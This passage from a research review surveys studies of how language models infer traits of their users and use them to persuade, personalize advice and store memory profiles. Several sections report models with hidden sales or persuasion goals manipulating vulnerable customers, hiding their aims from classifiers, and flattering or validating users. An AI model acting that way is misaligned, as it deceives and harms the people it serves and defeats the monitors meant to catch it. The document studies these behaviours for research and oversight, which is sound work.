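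An outsider can partly detect this behaviour. For replies that promoted the goal, a small classifier given only the reply was right 79% of the time about whether it exploited the customer's situation. Detecting whether a business had set the goal was much harder. When the model was instructed to hide its aim, classifiers trained on open sales pitches did little better than chance, though adding examples of hidden goals to their training helped considerably.

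The customers in these tests stated their vulnerability outright, so the results do not show whether models would infer an unstated vulnerability and exploit it. The conversations were also synthetic and only one message long, and no customer made a real choice.

### Does knowing the listener help?

Manipulation through a picture of the user would be a smaller threat if knowing about people made a model only slightly more persuasive. Experimental results on this seem to conflict, partly because the experiments made different comparisons.

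In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People whose GPT-4 opponent had this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people whose human opponent did not have it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). An increase of 81.2% in the odds would raise a 50% chance to 64.4%.

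This comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Measuring the effect of the information alone requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error in September 2026. The estimated gain is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the experiment can't rule out that the information had no effect. Yet *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) attributes the whole 81.2% to personalization.

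*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect more precisely, with a much larger sample. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers personalized the arguments in three ways: adding the person's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning on personal data, and using a reward model to choose replies suited to the person. On a 100-point scale of agreement, personalization added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

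The two studies are compatible because the interval in the corrected debate result includes both a small effect and a large one. For political arguments, the larger study gives the better estimate, and it suggests that a profile helps only a little.

However, neither study compared a model that had a picture of its listener with one that had none. The models without a profile still read everything the person wrote and could adapt to it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation shifted opinions 2.9 to 3.6 points more than a 200-word written message. Some of that advantage may come from responding to the individual, although a conversation also gives a model time to present more facts. To isolate the effect of the latent user model, researchers would have to remove it during the conversation, for instance by editing activations, and measure whether people were harder to persuade.

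The kind of information probably matters too. Knowing that someone is 58 and works part-time lets a model choose relatable examples, but it doesn't reveal which objection is stopping them from changing their mind. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) similarly distinguishes framing a message with someone's background from addressing what determines their behaviour. The picture also has to be accurate. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse in both.

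A small experiment bears directly on the case of the low mood. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four conversations each with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. People's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position in those conversations than in the others, on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the data, compared with 12 of 46 without.

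The effect is large compared with those in the political studies, but the estimate is imprecise. When the chatbot received the data, it was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. The improvement may come from a more assertive style rather than an accurate reading of anyone's feelings. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would distinguish between these explanations.

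### From simulated users to real people

Simulated users are a poor guide to how often manipulation happens. A model can learn to exploit a simulator's quirks during training, and the simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues approved of harmful replies because their prompts led them to. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with synthetic participants than with real ones.

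That study also shows why researchers need to measure tactics and effects separately. It involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two thirds of them talked to Gemini about public policy, investments or food supplements, and the rest read information cards on the same subjects. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative tactics when its instructions asked for them, and 8.8% did when the instructions gave only the goal and told it not to deceive. Yet the two sets of instructions often led to similar changes in people's beliefs and choices. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A benchmark that counts tactics could therefore misrepresent the danger, though the tactics may wrong people even when they don't work.

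Evidence from real people supports the second premise, that harmful influence can earn approval. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people made worse choices when their AI adviser had a hidden objective, and adding elaborate psychological tactics made little further difference. Jiang and colleagues report that the odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold in this experiment, while participants still rated the advisers as helpful. The participants were acting out hypothetical problems, but their ratings would have rewarded the advisers that misled them.

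In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, with or without personalization. How close they felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But personalization did affect their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. This could matter for manipulation if it changes how much a model learns about its users.

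There is much less evidence about deployed assistants than about what models can do in experiments. Jiang and colleagues tested commercial models, but wrote the sales instructions themselves. Zhang and colleagues compared six publicly released models trained for empathy with their base models. Five of the six sided more often with posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. None sided more often only with people who wanted validation, so this was general leniency rather than targeting. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 also doesn't describe the model singling out susceptible people.

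Cheng and colleagues studied conversations that fed six people's delusions. These come closer to the feared outcome, but the study didn't compare the six with less vulnerable people who had said similar things, so it can't show whether the models treated the six differently. Jiang and colleagues' paired messages could provide that comparison. Researchers could send them to a company's live assistant, without adding a sales goal, and check whether it gives worse advice to the customer who is anxious or short of money.

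## Personalization from inferred traits

What a model infers about its user also shapes the ordinary help it gives, even when it isn't flattering the user or trying to sell anything. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the term implicit personalization for a model inferring someone's background from cues in a prompt and tailoring its response to match. The user hasn't asked for this and may not know it is happening.

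### Three routes to the same reply

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan three days in Lisbon, and it suggests hostels, tram passes and free museums. She may have asked it to keep the trip under €300. The product may have stored a note from an earlier chat that she travels on a tight budget. Or the model may have inferred that she doesn't earn much after she mentioned swapping night shifts with her flatmate.

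| Why the reply is cheap | What she can see | How she can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| She stated a budget | Her own message | State a different budget |
| The product stored a profile | Saved entries or a summary, possibly incomplete | Edit or delete the entry, or turn memory off |
| The model inferred a low income | Only the reply | Contradict the guess, if she notices it |

Inference is the hardest of these routes for her to notice. Hostels are common advice for Lisbon, so she can't tell whether everyone would have got the same list. The routes can also combine. If the product saves the model's guess about her income, the guess becomes part of her profile and affects later conversations.

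### What people gain

Inference is most useful when it concerns what someone needs. Someone asking for the definition of a mortgage needs a different explanation from someone asking how to recalculate an amortization schedule. Zeng and colleagues trained an assistant to anticipate its user's reactions, and it did better than the same assistant without that training, but the users were simulated.

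Results with real people are more mixed. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people had ChatGPT draft a profile of them from their past chats, including preferences it inferred on about ten topics. They could edit the profile, and they added recent events from their lives. They then compared pairs of replies to real questions they had asked. The same model wrote both replies, one with nine entries from the person's profile and one without.

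| Condition | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, where relevant | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, where relevant | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
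| Gemini 3.1 Pro, where relevant | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

Personal information can therefore improve a reply, but the effect depends on the model. The researchers picked questions for which memory changed the reply a lot, so the figures don't show how often memory matters in everyday use. The judgments were also noisy. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same reply 68% of the time.

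People tended to prefer the personalized reply when the memories were relevant and justified its assumptions. They disliked replies that assumed more about them than their question supported. Length and the number of headings predicted their choices even better, so part of the apparent benefit of personalization may come from formatting.

AI judges chose personalized replies much more often than people did. Among pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the personalized reply 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the memories, chose it 67% of the time, and a reward model given the same information chose it 81% of the time. A developer who used such judges in training would reward more personalization than these users wanted.

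### Stereotypes against a stated identity

Guesses about what group a person belongs to are riskier than guesses about what they need. *Reading Between the Prompts* measured how strongly its probes reacted to stereotypes, which they did even when users had said they belonged to another group. The researchers ran 14,000 templated conversations, each with an introduction and six requests for advice, on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The requests were about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, and were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. In one conversation, a user introduces himself as a man and then asks about clothing design.

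When users had not stated their race but asked about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe of Gemma's activations classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Stating an identity reduced inferences based on stereotypes, but often did not prevent them. In Gemma, when users said they were white or non-binary and then raised topics stereotypical of another group, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated one in 24% to 39%. Llama was more stable, though its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

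The models' answers changed less than the probe readings. When users who had not stated their group asked about it directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more stereotyping. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop. When stereotypes conflicted with the gender a user had stated, only Gemma consistently mentioned the wrong gender more often, in an extra 8% to 26% of its answers to indirect questions.

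Every message after the introduction in these conversations contained a stereotype, which is a much stronger signal than most people give. Yan and colleagues also used one hint per message. Depending on the model, hints at a user's race, gender or age significantly changed the film recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups tested. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models.

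### Unequal answers

Bad medical or salary advice can do more harm than a poor film recommendation. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, asked seven models 1,666 questions, including ones about symptoms, legal rights, government benefits and pay. They presented the user as one of ten personas, each defined by a single trait, such as being Hispanic or over 55. They conveyed the trait in six ways: through a direct statement or a typical name, each placed in either the user's message or the system message, and through an earlier conversation written by either a real person or a model.

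A study of 10.5 million replies tested 24 combinations of task and trait for significant differences between groups. It found differences in 20 when the user stated the trait, in nine when the model saw a real person's conversation, and in only one when the system message gave a name. The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older personas, but only if the prompt stated their age. When the models judged who was at fault in a personal conflict, conversations often led to a difference between Black and White personas, and stating the persona's race instead reversed that difference.

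A bias test that uses only one cue can therefore give a misleading result. Stating a trait may exaggerate the bias, because a model can treat "I am 60" as a request to use that fact. The results for real conversations are also uncertain, because each persona had only five conversations and the researchers didn't control their topics.

The subject of the conversation matters a great deal. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took about 34,500 real conversations whose users had reported their own traits, added the same advice questions to the end of each, and compared the answers of three models. Where the salary the models told users to ask for differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommended salaries could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.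 In the yes-or-no domains, at most two answers in 50 differed between groups.

For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers compared pairs of users who did or did not share a demographic group and a topic. The table gives the average difference in recommended salary.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting. Changing the topic adds about $170 to $190, while changing the group adds at most $25.

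The models probably weren't inferring much about who the users were. Kimi K2.6, a far larger model than the three that gave advice, guessed seven traits from single conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Zaman and Garimella inferred country and gender more successfully, but they used people's collected ChatGPT messages rather than single conversations.

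This weakens the fourth premise of the argument for demographic traits. Much of the variation in advice that looks like a response to the user's identity may be a response to the topic. These differences can still disadvantage some groups. For example, the models recommended slightly lower salaries to younger people, partly because younger people talk about job hunting more often. Models might also infer traits from the topic itself, such as assuming that someone who asks about cheap flights is short of money. The study did not test for such inferences.

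Findings on education and language also vary with the cue. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) gave models short biographies of users before asking factual questions. Every model did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and the gap was widest for people with little formal education who were also foreign or non-native speakers. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. But in the real conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, education and English proficiency were among the traits with the smallest differences in advice.

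The two results are compatible. A biography describes the person openly, while a conversation only hints at their schooling, and a model can give someone the same salary figure as everyone else but still make more factual errors for them. The participants whose conversations Neplenbroek and colleagues used also came through data-labelling platforms, so probably few of them had very little education or English. The older result is worth retesting on current models, with real messages instead of biographies.

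### What memory features add

A stored profile can preserve a wrong guess about a user that would otherwise usually disappear when the conversation ends. In June 2025, Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduced parts of a profile that the software developer Simon Willison had extracted from ChatGPT. The profile recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, and was an avid birdwatcher who was fond of pelicans. It also included judgments about his habits, such as that he often cross-checks information, and classified 30 of his last 121 messages as good interactions.

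Such profiles are now common. Anthropic gave all Claude users persistent memory in March 2026, and according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*, it is on by default. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* says that Claude saves individual topics during a chat and keeps a separate memory for each project. On Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until an owner turns it on. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says that the feature focuses on work, so Claude may not keep unrelated personal details that a user imports.

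Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not delete memories saved from it, so OpenAI advises users to delete both. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information it derived from them for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats. AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that users can correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and check the sources behind a personalized reply. A temporary chat can still draw on existing memories unless the user first chooses the unpersonalized option.

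Stored information can also affect answers to which it is irrelevant. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of memories and a question to which some of the memories were irrelevant. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases, most often when memories about education affected answers about health. The rate for GPT-5.2 was only 4%, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of a separate set of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 was more prone to distortion, at 18%, but failed to make full use of helpful memories in only 2% of cases.

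The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was bad, so the 53% doesn't estimate how often this happens to users. When the researchers replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested memory software with 1,700 questions about 20 users, measuring irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%. Some drop was inevitable, since a model without memories has no stored personal details to bring up. Another likely cause was that the software kept retrieving memories unrelated to the question, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, even after adjusting for length.

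Filtering memories more strictly reduces leaks of irrelevant memories but also makes models fail to use helpful ones more often. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, leaks fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the memories cut leaks to 31% and raised those failures from 19% to 27%.

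Withdrawing consent may not undo the inferences a system has already made. *MemShift* (2026) tested memory systems on invented people and found that every stored derived memory it measured still leaked after the user revoked consent. Derived profiles also contain facts about third parties, such as where a user's friends live and work, and those friends may have no account through which to delete them.

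### Letting users see and edit the picture

Memory pages show what a product has stored, but not what the model infers during a conversation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used their probes of Llama-2-Chat to build a dashboard beside the chat window. It displayed a live reading for each of the four traits, with a confidence level, though these readings may partly reflect the user's wording. Users could fix a trait at a chosen value, which steered the model's activations, and then regenerate the reply.

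Nineteen people used the dashboard while getting advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, its readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all messages, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). A wrong reading could still be useful. When one man kept getting suggestions for dresses, the dashboard explained them by showing that the model had classified him as a woman.

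The controls also exposed biases. When one participant lowered his socioeconomic status, the model shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. In a separate test by the researchers, the model first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they set the user's status to low, it responded that there were no direct flights. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match who she was.

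Fixing a trait pushes the model harder than a normal conversation might, so these cases show how it can treat people differently but don't measure how often it does. Participants' reactions were mostly favourable. They rated their wish to see the model's picture of them at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to control it at 6.0. Many trusted the chatbot more when the picture was right and lost trust when they found stereotypes.

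However, five of the 19 participants called the display uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, some because they expected advertisers to use the information. One pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to select "low" to get suitable advice. A chatbot that labels a user female could hurt him if his friends already mock him as feminine. Most participants were students or researchers and nearly half had doctorates, so other people may react differently.

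A company could reduce the discomfort by showing the inferences only on request, or only when they change a reply, but users would then be less likely to notice a wrong guess.

### Removing a trait, or asking

Developers could also stop an inference from affecting the answer. The simplest method is to instruct the model to ignore the user's characteristics, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found that this worked only for political questions. The activation edits that Yan and colleagues tested were often more effective. On Qwen3-8B, they reduced the share of recommended films associated with the hinted race by 9 to 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. The strongest edit lowered the three tested models' scores on a general exam benchmark by at most 2.8 points.

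When conversations contained two kinds of hint, only three of 18 attempts significantly reduced the effect of one kind without changing the effect of the other. Yan and colleagues also warn that removing age could stop a model from giving a child suitable recommendations.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, steering towards a stated identity also made the models mention the user's real group more often, and at high strengths the answers were only the group's name. A man who wants help with clothing design gains little if the answers keep mentioning that he is a man. When users had not stated a group, the researchers steered the models towards "no information" instead, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

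Asking the user avoids the guess. In the Lisbon example, the model could ask "What's your budget?" and learn the fact its reply depends on, without asking about the woman's income or inferring it from her shifts. There is less evidence for asking than for the other remedies. Questions also delay the answer, and one about race or health can be as intrusive as a guess.

Assistants have the clearest reason to ask users for information when a mistake could be dangerous. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) tested assistants that compress old conversations to save space on a user's device. With full memory, an allergy mentioned in passing was still available 97% of the time when a later question depended on it. After compression, it was available at most 1% of the time. The paper recommends keeping such facts in a separate record that people can check, and designing the assistant to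 ask when it doesn't know. For example, an assistant can ask about allergies before it suggests a recipe, which takes the user a few seconds to answer.
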